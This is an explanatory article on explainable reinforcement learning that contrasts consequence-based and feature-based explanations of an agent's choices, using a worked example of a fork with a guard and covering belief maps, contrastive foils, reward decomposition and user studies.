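# Explaining a reinforcement learning agent by its expected consequences or by the features that influenced it

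## What does it mean to explain an agent's choice?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers have applied it to video games, traffic lights, power grids and the heating of buildings. The rule a modern agent learns is usually stored in a neural network as a large set of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them, so someone who sees the agent do something odd has no obvious way to find out why. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain such choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on the subject.

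Researchers commonly explain a reinforcement learning agent's choice in one of two ways. A consequence-based explanation shows the events, states or rewards that the agent expects to follow from its action. A feature-based explanation shows which parts of the agent's input influenced the action. Both can be accurate about the same choice and still give a person different ideas of the agent.

### States, rewards and Q-values

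At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state. A state consists of features, such as the positions of objects or the pixels of a screen. The agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses an action in each state is its policy. (Some policies name one action outright; others give each action a probability.)

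A good policy has to look beyond the next reward, because an action that earns nothing now may lead to a large reward later. The quantity that the agent tries to make large is therefore the return: the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counted for less by a discount factor. If the discount factor is γ, a number between 0 and 1, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and the reward at step k has a weight of γ to the power k−1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts in full at step 1, as 9 at step 2 and as about 5.9 at step 6.

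The Q-value of an action is the agent's learned estimate of the average return from taking that action in a given state and then following its policy. This estimate may be wrong. Many agents take the action with the highest Q-value, but others learn a policy directly and would need a somewhat different treatment.

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and accurate Q-values stands at a fork. Its move at the fork is step 1. If it goes left, a guard catches it at step 2 with probability 0.2, and it loses 10 points and the episode (one complete run of the task) ends. Otherwise, it reaches the goal at step 3 and earns 10 points. If it goes right, it meets no guard and reaches the goal at step 6, also earning 10 points. No other step gives a reward.

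On the left, the goal at step 3 is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, and the agent gets there with probability 0.8, which contributes 6.48. Capture at step 2 is worth −10 × 0.9 = −9, with probability 0.2, which contributes −1.80. On the right there is only the goal, certain and late. So:

Q(Left) = 6.48 − 1.80 = 4.68

Q(Right) = 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90

The agent goes right, but not only because of the guard. If the discount factor were 0.8, the long walk would count more heavily against going right, so the agent would go left, for a value of 3.52 rather than 3.28. At the original 0.9, it would also go left if the guard caught it less than about 13% of the time. The choice depends on the guard, the lengths of the two paths and the discount factor together, so any short explanation will leave something out.

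### Why a Q-value is not yet a reason

Someone who sees 4.68 and 5.90 learns only which action the agent prefers and by how much. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such numbers leave out the advantages and disadvantages behind the preference. Here they leave out the guard, which most people would want to hear about first.

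The information goes missing during learning. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the agent takes action a in state s, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and moves its old estimate a little way towards a new target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and "max" selects the best action a′ available in the next state. On the left-hand path, the state just after the fork comes to have a value of 5.2, because a one-in-five chance of losing 10 at once contributes −2 and a four-in-five chance of earning 10 one step later contributes 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. The rule passes only 0.9 × 5.2 = 4.68 back to the fork, a single number that combines the guard and the goal. A corridor with no guard and a certain prize of 5.2 at step 2 would give the fork the same Q-value.

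Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, call the Q-value a bottleneck because one cannot, in general, work back from it to the future the agent expects. Their short proof uses an example in which the first move takes the agent to an upper or a lower node. At each node, one action earns 2 and the other earns 1, with no discounting. Both first moves are therefore worth 2, and someone who sees only that value cannot tell which of the two equally good routes the agent expects to follow. They conclude that an explainer must gather the missing information while the agent trains.

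The proof is sound, but it covers only cases where routes tie for best and the observer has only the values. An observer who can also run the agent in a copy of its environment can watch where it goes, but what happens in that run may not match what the agent learned to expect.

### What for, and how come

"Why" can mean "how come" or "what for". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, draws this distinction, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. "Why are planets spherical?" asks how come, and the answer is physics, since their roundness serves no purpose. "Why are ball bearings spherical?" asks what for, and the answer is their designer's purpose. Both questions apply to a reinforcement learning agent, because it is a mechanism that turns inputs into actions and training has shaped that mechanism to obtain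 reward. Roughly, a feature-based explanation answers "how come" and a consequence-based explanation answers "what for".

Much of the early work explained only which features of the input influenced an agent's choice. Yau and colleagues trace this to methods that researchers built for classifiers, programs that attach a label to an image or a record. A classifier's task ends with the label, so there is only the input's influence on that label to explain. An agent's action often matters because of something that happens many decisions later, which a picture of the present input does not show. Yau and colleagues instead look for the future states that made an action look preferable, and state that they do not try to explain the internal computation that attached a particular value to it. Their explanation can fully describe those states without identifying which pixels mattered.

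Anderson and colleagues describe the same division using terms from Lim and Dey, who sort explanations of intelligent systems by the kind of information they supply. "Input" explanations describe the information the system reasons from. They include saliency maps, which lay a heat map over the agent's input. "Output" explanations describe the result of the system's reasoning. Anderson and colleagues put reward decomposition in this group because it splits a Q-value into one part for each type of reward. "Output" is broader than "consequence", though, since a bare Q-value is also an output but gives little information about what will happen.

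Among methods that explain a single action, the survey by Saulières lists 54 works under "Feature Importance", 31 under "Expected Outcomes", and another four that use both. Of the feature-importance works, 32 produce saliency maps, which require the state to be an image, and most experiments with these maps used Atari video games. The expected-outcome works mostly show future states, with future rewards the next most common. Feature-based methods are probably more numerous partly because several popular ones are classifier tools that researchers could apply to an agent with little change. Their greater number is not evidence that they explain agents better.

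The field has no agreed taxonomy, and the boundary between the two groups has to be drawn carefully. A counterfactual state, for instance, is a slightly altered version of the actual state in which the agent would have acted differently. An example is the same fork without the guard, where the agent goes left. Saulières classes this as a feature explanation because it shows which part of the input would have to change, but a reader may well take it as a hint about consequences. Dazeley and colleagues, whose rival scheme Saulières also describes, distinguish the effects of what the agent perceives from the effects of what it does.

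*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) argues that people tend to look for goals, desires or rewards, and that a list of the conditions relevant to a single action does not satisfy them. Yau and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that around 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions. This is a good reason to try consequence-based explanations, but it does little to show that they work. Malle studies how people explain one another's behavior, and people have intentions in a sense that a simple agent may not. On the account that *Intention-aware policy graphs* adopts, the content of an intention is a state of affairs to which the agent commits itself. The agent at the fork makes no such commitment and only compares two estimates, moves, and compares again. Saying that it "wants to avoid the guard" is a convenient summary of those estimates, but it could mislead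 someone into expecting the agent to be cautious everywhere.

### Why this rather than that?

People who ask why an event happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had expected. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms, calling the event that occurred the fact and the alternative the foil. For an agent, the foil may be another action or a whole other policy. The person asking often leaves the foil unstated, and that alone can make an answer fail. For example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leave it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would account for either.

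At the fork, the obvious foil is Left, and the agent has a Q-value for it, so the two actions are easy to compare. If the question were why the agent went right rather than stood still, the answer would be the goal, and the guard would be irrelevant.

A foil is easy to confuse with a counterfactual cause. A foil is an alternative outcome, such as the agent going left, while a counterfactual cause is a change to something that may have produced the actual outcome, such as removing the guard. Consequence-based explanations are well suited to foils because one can compare the expected results of two actions. To test a counterfactual cause, one can alter the input and see whether the action changes, which suits feature-based explanations.

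The explanation also depends on the form of the question. Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers whose work the review discusses, distinguish contrasts between two properties of one thing, between two things, and between two times. If the agent went right today and left yesterday, the natural answer is a feature of its surroundings that changed, perhaps that the guard was absent yesterday. If two agents face the same fork and only one goes right, the surroundings cannot explain the difference, and one has to look at what each agent learned to expect or how heavily it discounts future rewards. Van Bouwel and Weber also deny that every why-question has a hidden foil. Some people only want to know how a thing came about, and a comparison with Left would not answer their question.

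### From one decision to a picture of the agent

The explanations so far are local, meaning that each concerns one decision in one state. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole. One common form is the policy summary, which shows selected examples of the agent's behaviour across many states. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent needs to know about the policy, but a local explanation is usually simpler to produce and to read. Anderson and colleagues explain each decision locally and expect people to build a general understanding from these explanations. That is reasonable, but people may generalise incorrectly. From the fork alone, one person might conclude that the agent always avoids guards, and another that it always prefers a certain reward to a risky one. Both would be wrong, because the agent's choice depends on the length of the safe path. If that path were two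 steps longer, its value would fall to 4.78, still just above that of Left, but with a third extra step the agent would go Left and risk the guard.

Each of these people has formed a mental model, an internal picture of how the agent works that they use to describe and predict it. Anderson and colleagues hold that a good mental model lets a person understand a system's behaviour and that a very good one lets them predict it. The mental model is in the person's head, so a researcher can only infer it from what the person says and does.

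Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the agent's choice. Saulières reports a closely related concept, fidelity, which is the extent to which the explainer's output matches the model's decision-making process. Kulesza and colleagues, on whose principles Anderson and colleagues built their explanations, divide the idea into soundness, which is whether each part of an explanation is true of the system, and completeness, which is how much of the system the explanation covers. "It went right because of the guard" is sound if the agent did respond to the guard, but it is far from complete because it omits the path lengths and the discounting.

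An explanation can also be persuasive without being faithful. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a justification, which gives the reasons a decision is good, from an explanation of the process that led to it. Suppose an engineer works out the odds at the fork by hand and says the agent went right to avoid a one-in-five risk. That is a good reason to go right. But if the agent had learned to turn right at every fork, whether or not a guard was there, the engineer would be describing their own reasoning rather than the agent's. Feature-based explanations can fail in a similar way when a highlighted object catches the viewer's eye but had little to do with the action.

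### The fork, explained twice

Suppose the agent has the Q-values derived above at the fork, the guard is visible in its input, and deleting the guard from that input makes the agent go left. We can now give both explanations of its choice, with Left as the foil. According to the same review, people accept causes more readily than bare probabilities, which is a reason to name the guard as well as the odds.

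A consequence-based explanation is that the agent went right because it expects to reach the goal safely at step 6, whereas it expects the left route to be faster but to carry a one-in-five chance that the guard will catch it first.

Feature-based: the agent went right because the guard beside the left-hand path, which is part of its input, lowered its Q-value for going left.

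## How can an agent explain a choice by what it expects to happen?

The consequence-based explanation of the fork relied on the guard's one-in-five odds, the step at which it strikes, and the two arrival times at the goal. An agent that has learned only Q-values can't provide any of these, so its explainer must get the expected future from elsewhere. Researchers have simulated that future, had the agent record it during training, or replayed what happened the last time the agent was in a similar position.

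### Simulating two policies

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) use a small grid world in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. The agent starts at the bottom left and has to reach the top right without meeting a trap or a monster, and it gets a small penalty for walking through forest. It receives its coordinates, the contents of the neighbouring tiles and a numerical reward, which would mean little to someone asking why it took a detour.

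The method needs a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. If the environment does not come with one, engineers can train a separate model. A program can then simulate n steps from the present state, applying the policy's action and taking the next state from the model at each step.

This produces a list of coordinates, so van der Waa and colleagues train classifiers to translate it. Some classifiers attach concepts to states, such as "next to a trap" or "in the forest". Others predict the outcomes of an action, such as reaching the goal, and the designer marks each outcome as good or bad. The agent still learns from the original states and rewards, so the labels do not affect its policy. However, explanations cannot include anything that nobody defined a label for, such as a slippery floor.

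The user's question supplies the foil. In their example, the user asks why the agent moves up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The program turns this suggestion into a whole policy by adding two sets of values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the Q-values that the agent learned, Q_I is a bonus for the actions in the user's suggestion, and Q_f is the total from which the foil policy chooses. Van der Waa and colleagues use a bonus instead of forcing the agent to follow the suggestion because they want to show how this agent would carry it out, with its own way of choosing actions and everything else it has learned.

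To learn Q_I, the program simulates the suggestion and gives the suggested action a_f this reward in each simulated state s:

(γ_f / γ) × w × [R(s, a_f) − R(s, a_t)] × (1 + ε)

Here a_t is the action the agent would normally take, and ε sets how strongly the foil policy prefers the suggested action. A separate discount factor, γ_f, sets how strictly the policy keeps to the suggestion. When γ_f is 0, the simulated agent must take the suggested action while it is near the present state, but when γ_f is near 1, the agent may briefly take other actions if they give it more chances to follow the suggestion later. The weight w is exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the present state and σ is a setting. It falls from 1 at the present state to 0.37 at distance σ and about 0.0001 at 3σ, so the foil policy gradually returns to the learned one as d grows.

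The formula has a problem if R is the ordinary reward, as Van der Waa and colleagues' notation implies. At the fork, neither turn earns an immediate reward, so the bracket is zero and the foil policy would still go right. They explain more clearly in words that the suggested action should end up with a higher value than the learned one. That requires a bonus larger than the gap in Q-values, which at the fork is 5.90 − 4.68 = 1.22. A bonus of 1.35, for example, raises Left to 6.03, and the foil policy goes left.

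The program then simulates both policies and translates both paths into labels. To answer the user's question, it can take either the relative complement, which is the labels on the agent's path but not the foil's, or the symmetric difference, which is the labels on only one of the two paths. A sentence template turns the result into text that names the agent's most common action over the next n steps, the situations it will come across, and the good and bad outcomes.

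### What the user would read at the fork

Suppose the designer has defined four labels: "beside a guard", "in the long corridor", "caught" and "at the goal". The user asks why the agent goes right rather than left, and the program simulates six steps of each policy. If the environment is probabilistic, van der Waa and colleagues propose following the most probable transition at each step. The simulated path to the right has the labels "in the long corridor" and "at the goal", and the path to the left has "beside a guard" and "at the goal".

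The relative complement is "in the long corridor", which is no reason to go right. The agent goes right to avoid the guard on the left, and when an agent acts to avoid something, the reason will often lie on the path it did not take. The symmetric difference works better because it also includes "beside a guard". A user could read that the agent will pass through a long corridor if it goes right and will pass a guard if it goes left.

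Even so, the user does not learn that the guard might catch the agent. The guard misses four times out of five, so the simulation follows the most probable path, past the guard to the goal, and never shows the 20% risk that decides the agent's choice. The outcome classifier could report this risk, since it can return a probability for each outcome, but van der Waa and colleagues don't specify how probable an outcome must be before the explanation mentions it.

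A safer approach is to simulate each policy many times and report how often each outcome occurs. About 200 of every 1,000 runs to the left would end in capture. Van der Waa and colleagues allow for something similar, a Markov chain that keeps all the possible transitions and their probabilities, but their templates describe a single path. That path may not be the most probable one overall, because the program follows the most probable transition at each step. For example, one first step might have a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, while another has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation. The program would then describe a path with a probability of 0.06 instead of the one with a probability of 0.4.

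The set difference also ignores timing. Both paths contain "at the goal", so the difference removes that label and doesn't show that the left-hand route is three steps shorter. The explanation also depends on how many steps the program simulates. If it stopped after three, the agent on the left would have reached the goal and the agent on the right would still be walking, so the right-hand agent's choice would look like a mistake.

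Errors in the transition model are harder to notice. They build up over a simulation. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets six steps in a row right about 74% of the time. Errors are especially likely in the foil, because it takes the agent where its policy normally does not go and where the model has probably seen few examples. If the agent tried the left-hand path ten times before settling on the right, there is about an 11% chance that the guard never caught it. A model trained on ten such attempts would show the left-hand path as safe, and the resulting explanation would read as smoothly as a correct one.

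Van der Waa and colleagues ran a pilot survey with 82 participants, who saw pairs of example explanations for the grid world. Participants chose the explanation in each pair that better helped them understand the agent, then said which properties had guided their choices. They preferred explanations that addressed the agent's strategy rather than a single action, and explanations with ample information. The researchers note that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial.

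The pilot cannot show that the explanations help, because it measured only stated preferences and did not test whether participants could predict the agent's behaviour or find a fault in it. People may also misjudge their own understanding. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that users' ratings of their understanding did not correlate with their accuracy. Some of the pilot's examples were contrastive, but contrast was not among the properties participants could give as a reason for their preference.

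### Recording the expected future during training

A simulation shows what the transition model predicts, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. Suppose someone removes the guard after training and updates the model. Both paths are now safe and the left-hand one is shorter, so a simulation shows no reason to go right. The agent still goes right because its Q-values were learned when the guard was there.

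Yau and colleagues try to capture the agent's own expectation. Alongside the Q-values, their agent learns what they call a belief map. For each state s and action a, the map H(s, a) is an array with one entry for every state-action pair in the environment. Each entry holds the number of times the agent expects to visit that pair later, with later visits counted for less by the discount factor. In Q-learning, the update is

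H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α (1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a))

where 1(s, a) is an array with a 1 at the current pair and zeros elsewhere, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. This is the Q-learning rule with the reward replaced by a record of where the agent is. Every time the agent revises a Q-value, it revises the map in the same proportion and from the same experience. The map has no effect on the Q-values, so the agent learns the same policy as it would without it.

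For this to work, the reward must depend only on the state and action. Yau and colleagues had to add states to their version of blackjack for this reason, such as "hit and bust", and the fork needs a separate state for being caught. Once the agent has learned accurate values, its maps for the two turns contain these entries for the states that carry a reward:

| State | Reward | Entry for Left | Entry for Right |
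|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | −10 | 0.180 | 0 |
| At the goal | 10 | 0.648 | 0.590 |
| Sum of reward × entry | | 4.68 | 5.90 |

The entry for capture on the left is its probability multiplied by one step of discounting, 0.2 × 0.9. The bottom row reproduces the Q-values, and subtracting one column from the other gives a contrastive explanation. Going right loses 0.58 on the goal because the agent arrives later, but gains 1.80 by avoiding capture. The net advantage is still 1.22, but the explanation now shows that it comes from avoiding the guard.

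Each entry combines probability with delay, so similar entries can mean different things. The 0.648 stands for an 80% chance of reaching the goal at step 3, but a certain arrival at step 5 would give 0.656. With a discount factor of 1, which Yau and colleagues used for blackjack, an entry is the expected number of visits.

Yau and colleagues prove that the map matches the Q-values exactly throughout training if the agent stores both in tables and starts them at zero. The match holds even when the Q-values are wrong, so the map can also help explain an agent's mistakes. They trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past games. With a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, the poorly trained agent's map gave too much weight to going bust after drawing a card, which explained why the agent stopped drawing too early. A forward simulation shows what will happen if the agent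 draws, but not that the agent gave going bust too much weight.

In another of their tests, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Rerunning the simulation from the same starting point always gives the same result, yet the belief map spreads over many states. Yau and colleagues attribute the spread to the agent's coarse view of the system, which sorts positions and speeds into a few bins and so leaves the agent uncertain about what comes next. The simulation is therefore better for predicting the next run, and the map is better for explaining why the agent values an action. A large difference between the two is also useful when looking for a fault.

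The map's main drawback is its size. The pole task has only 162 binned states and two actions, but the map needs 324 entries for every state-action pair. For larger problems, Yau and colleagues train a second neural network to estimate the map, but this loses the guarantee of an exact match. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, objects that the method requires knowledge of the whole state space, so it can't be used in most complex environments. Yau and colleagues suggest, but did not test, learning the map over a short list of human concepts instead, so that a chess program could explain a move by the pinned knight it expects later.

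### Can the expected future be recovered after training?

An agent that has already been trained has no belief map, and the earlier proof by Yau and colleagues shows that its Q-values are not always enough to reconstruct one. A variation on the fork example shows what information the map would have preserved.

Suppose the guard catches the agent 12.8% of the time instead of 20%. Left and Right are then both worth about 5.90. If the agent starts one square before the fork, moving forward is worth 0.9 × 5.90 = 5.31 whichever way it later turns, so the value at the start doesn't show whether the agent expects to meet the guard. A belief map does show this, because its entry for capture at the start is about 0.10 if the agent settled on Left during training and 0 if it settled on Right. If the agent broke the tie differently at different times, the map will hold a mixture of the two futures.

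Despite the proof, a trained agent can still reveal something about the future. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that take a goal as part of their input and can achieve many different goals, including long sequences of sub-goals. It proves that such an agent's policy contains an approximate transition model and gives an algorithm for extracting it. The algorithm repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. A capable agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve, so each choice reveals something about the probabilities in its environment.

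The accuracy of the extracted model depends on the agent's ability. For a transition with true probability P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.2, an agent that handles 51 sub-goals as well as possible yields an estimate within 0.08. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes may reveal nothing, and Richens and colleagues prove this too.

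The two proofs are compatible. Yau and colleagues consider an agent trained on a single reward function, so nobody can probe it by giving it other goals. Richens and colleagues aim to recover how the environment works rather than what the agent expects. They show that the same algorithm would recover the agent's own model if the agent acted almost optimally according to that model, but this assumption is hard to check in an agent that may be faulty. Their result is probably more useful for the method of van der Waa and colleagues, since a sufficiently general agent could supply the transition model for its own simulations. Richens and colleagues have so far demonstrated the extraction only in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions.

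### Replaying what happened before

The Dataset Similarity Explanation shows the user a video of what the agent did after a similar observation in the past, and uses neither a transition model nor a belief map. Towers developed it for agents that are already trained and describes it in his thesis.

The explainer stores a long record of the agent's observations and actions. It converts each observation into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, based on the activity inside the agent's neural network. To explain a new observation, it computes the embedding, finds the stored observation whose embedding is closest, and plays the record from there. Because chance can lead to different futures, the explainer can produce a second video by repeating the search without the moments around the first match. In his own survey, Towers showed two videos of 50 frames each, lasting five seconds.

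The method doesn't require anyone to define concepts or know the full set of states, so it works for Atari games, where the input is an image. The video also shows real events rather than the predictions of a model that may be wrong. In the later test by Towers and colleagues, the method was the most effective of four at helping people identify an agent's goal.

This method assumes that the agent will behave as it did in a similar situation, so its accuracy depends on how similarity is measured. Two images may differ by only a few pixels that determine whether a ghost catches the player. Because the embedding comes from the agent's own network, a detail that the network barely represents will hardly affect the match, even if it changes what happens next. The search also compares observations but not actions, so it can return a case where the agent acted differently.

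At the fork, the video would show the agent turning right, walking down the long corridor and reaching the goal, and the viewer would have to guess why it avoided the shorter route. A video of the foil exists only if the agent sometimes went left, perhaps while exploring at random. Even with two such videos, there is a 64% chance that neither shows a capture, since the guard misses four times out of five. Two videos are a very small sample, but they are better than the single most probable path, which never includes the capture.

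### Does contrast help?

Van der Waa and colleagues built their method around the foil partly because a contrast can shorten the answer. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested whether contrastive explanations are easier to use.

Participants had to predict how an agent would move in a maze on a 20 × 20 grid, with a decision tree on the screen as the explanation. In the complete version, every branch ended in an action. In the contrastive version, some branches ended in "same as Alice". Alice was another player whose policy the participants had memorised: move up in the lower half of the maze, move down in the upper half, and stay put if blocked. Small trees had 4 or 5 end points and large ones had 9 or 10, and the researchers tested both versions in both sizes. Each participant answered four questions with each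 type of explanation.

Narayanan and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and expected most answers to be correct, so they used response time as their main measure. Participants answered significantly faster with a complete tree of either size than with a large contrastive tree. When both trees were small, the complete one had a similar advantage that just missed significance (p = 0.052). Participants also rated small complete trees as significantly easier than contrastive trees of either size. Even when the contrastive tree was small and the complete one was large, neither response time nor perceived difficulty differed significantly. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and did not differ significantly for any combination of sizes.

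A likely reason, which Narayanan and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that people had to keep Alice's policy in mind while reading the tree. The contrast shortened the explanation but added a step for the reader. They also suspect contrastive explanations would compare better with complete trees too large to read comfortably, which their study did not include.

The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 respondents for failing the practice questions, so the sample was selective. Narayanan and colleagues also generated the agent's policy at random from simple rules, rather than training it, and then fitted a tree to it. More importantly for consequence-based explanations, the trees showed only what the agent would do, not what would happen as a result. The result is therefore evidence against using contrast merely to shorten a description of a policy, especially when people have to memorise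 the foil first.

Contrast has a different purpose at the fork. The user's question already includes the foil, which is a single action rather than a whole policy. Even a complete account of the agent's own path, with its long corridor and its goal at step 6, would not include the guard.

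## How can expected reward be broken down into reasons?

At the fork, only two of the belief map's entries carried any reward. Reward decomposition takes less computation to show that the agent turned right because of the guard. The designer sorts the reward into a few named types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each.

### One Q-value for each type of reward

At the fork, the natural types are "goal" and "guard". At each step the environment gives the agent one number per type instead of a single total, and the agent learns a Q-value, Q_c, that counts only rewards of type c. An average of sums equals the sum of the averages, and discounting treats all types alike, so the parts add up to the ordinary Q-value:

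Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

This holds only if every part assumes the same policy, a condition that turns out to be easy to break. With accurate parts, the fork looks like this:

| Reward type | Left | Right | Right minus Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 6.48 | 5.90 | −0.58 |
| Guard | −1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Total | 4.68 | 5.90 | 1.22 |

Charting the Left and Right columns gives the agent's reward bars. The last column is a reward difference explanation, a term Erwig, Fern and colleagues introduced in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018). It uses Left as the foil, so positive numbers are reasons to go right and negative numbers are reasons to go left.

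### Learning parts that describe the same agent

Researchers summed separate Q-values to choose actions before they used them to explain those choices. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function. Every subagent supplies a Q-value for each action, and a central arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum.

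The subagents' values can add up to more than the agent can get if each subagent uses ordinary Q-learning, because each then assumes that later actions will be the best ones for its own reward. On the square before the fork, the goal subagent would assume a left turn, worth 6.48, and the guard subagent a right turn, worth 0. After one step of discounting, their sum is 5.83, but the agent can get at most 5.31. The extra value comes from an impossible future in which the agent takes the short path and also avoids the guard. Russell and Zimdars found that such local Q-learning leads to worse behaviour overall, whereas Sarsa leads to the best policy. Sarsa updates each value using the action that the agent actually takes next, so all the subagents learn about the same behaviour.

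Erwig and colleagues also used Sarsa, but to explain decisions. In their programs, the programmer leaves some choices to reinforcement learning and labels each reward with a type. In their example, an agent collects fruit on a grid while lightning strikes at random. The example has nine reward types, one for each fruit location and one for lightning.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues argue in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019) that Sarsa is less suitable for explanation than for control. An agent takes some random actions while it learns, and Sarsa includes their results in the parts of the expected reward. Suppose the agent turns left at random 5% of the time during training. On the square before the fork, its guard bar would be about −0.08, even though the finished agent never goes left. The distortion can be much larger. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning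 to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues blamed Sarsa for the heavy penalties that their agent predicted for hitting its own side. Less exploration would not solve the problem, because the agent has to try Left to learn an accurate value for it, and comparing another action with Left requires that value.

Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore adapted a rule from research on cooperating agents. The program first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total in the next state s′, then uses that action to update every part:

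Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α (r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a))

On the square before the fork, a⁺ is Right, so the goal part approaches 5.31 and the guard part approaches 0. Juozapaitis and colleagues gave the first proof that this rule converges to the best policy and to the correct parts. The proof assumes that the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state, so it does not cover neural networks. Ties are also a problem, because two equally good policies can have different bars.

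They also tested the rule in Cliffworld, a grid small enough for them to calculate the true value of each part. Both the new rule and Sarsa reached almost zero error there, so Sarsa's weakness does not always matter in practice. A method that trained each part independently did badly. Its agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. The bars showed that it expected to collect some gold as well as the treasure, because the gold part was calculated as if the agent would later go to the gold, which it never did.

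Decomposing reward takes more care in agents that learn a policy directly. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) modified soft actor-critic, which uses two networks to estimate each Q-value and takes the lower estimate to avoid overestimation. Their simplest version took the lower estimate separately for each reward type and performed significantly worse than the original. They corrected this by choosing the network with the lower total and using its estimates for every reward type. With a further change to reduce conflicts between the parts of the Q-value during training, the agent slightly outperformed the original across eight environments.

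### The smallest set of reasons that is enough

A chart with two bars is easy to read, but the reward function for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 had more than ten types of reward, each needing its own bar. Erwig and colleagues proposed showing only a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. At the fork, going right loses 0.58 on the goal and gains 1.80 on the guard, so the guard alone is a sufficient explanation.

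Juozapaitis and colleagues define the idea more fully. Let d be the sum of the disadvantages, ignoring their signs. The program adds advantages to a set, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds d. Let v be the sum of that set without its smallest advantage. To identify the disadvantages that made all those advantages necessary, the program finds the smallest group of disadvantages whose sum, again ignoring signs, exceeds v.

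Suppose the two paths also differ in coins, charging points, mud and tolls. Going right gains 1.80 on the guard, 0.50 on coins and 0.10 on charging, but loses 1.30 on mud, 0.58 on the goal and 0.05 on tolls. The losses total 1.93. The guard alone does not outweigh them, but the guard and coins together do, at 2.30. Removing the coins, the smaller of these two advantages, gives a v of 1.80, which mud and the goal together exceed at 1.88. The explanation is that the agent goes right because of the guard and the coins, despite the mud and the longer walk to the goal. Charging and tolls are left out.

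In the fruit grid, a single reward type was enough to explain the agent's preference in the vast majority of pairs of actions. One fruit worth 0.14 outweighed all the disadvantages of going right rather than left, which totaled about 0.12. Three fruits, worth 0.22 together, were needed to outweigh the disadvantages of going right rather than up, which totaled 0.20. These counts depend on how finely the designer divides the reward. If all the fruit belonged to one type, no explanation could list three fruits, and the user could not tell which fruit the agent was heading for.

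The method is least helpful when an action is better in every respect. In that case, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty, so the user learns that the action has no disadvantages but not which advantage is largest.

A tall bar may also barely affect the choice. The goal has the tallest bars at the fork, but if we remove them, Right still scores higher, 0 to −1.80. If we remove the guard's bars instead, the agent goes left. MacGlashan and colleagues call this effect influence and measure it by how far the agent's preferred action shifts when they leave out one type of reward. A type can contribute a large value and have almost no influence because the agent will receive most of that value whatever it does.

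### Splitting the reward by time

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits the Q-value by time step to show when the agent expects rewards, which a split by reward type doesn't show. Its method, temporal reward decomposition, replaces the single Q-value with N + 1 numbers that add up to it. The first N are the discounted rewards that the agent expects at each of the next N steps, and the last is the discounted sum of all the rewards it expects after that.

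With N = 6, the numbers for Left at the fork are 0, −1.80, 6.48, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the only number for Right that isn't zero is 5.90 at step 6. Dividing each by its discount weight gives the expected rewards themselves:

| Action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | −2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

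The table shows the longer walk, which appears in the reward bars only as a slightly shorter goal bar. If N were 3, the goal on the right would fall under "later", and the user would see 5.90 but not when it was due. For long tasks, Towers and colleagues can group several steps into each number, which extends the horizon but makes the timing less precise.

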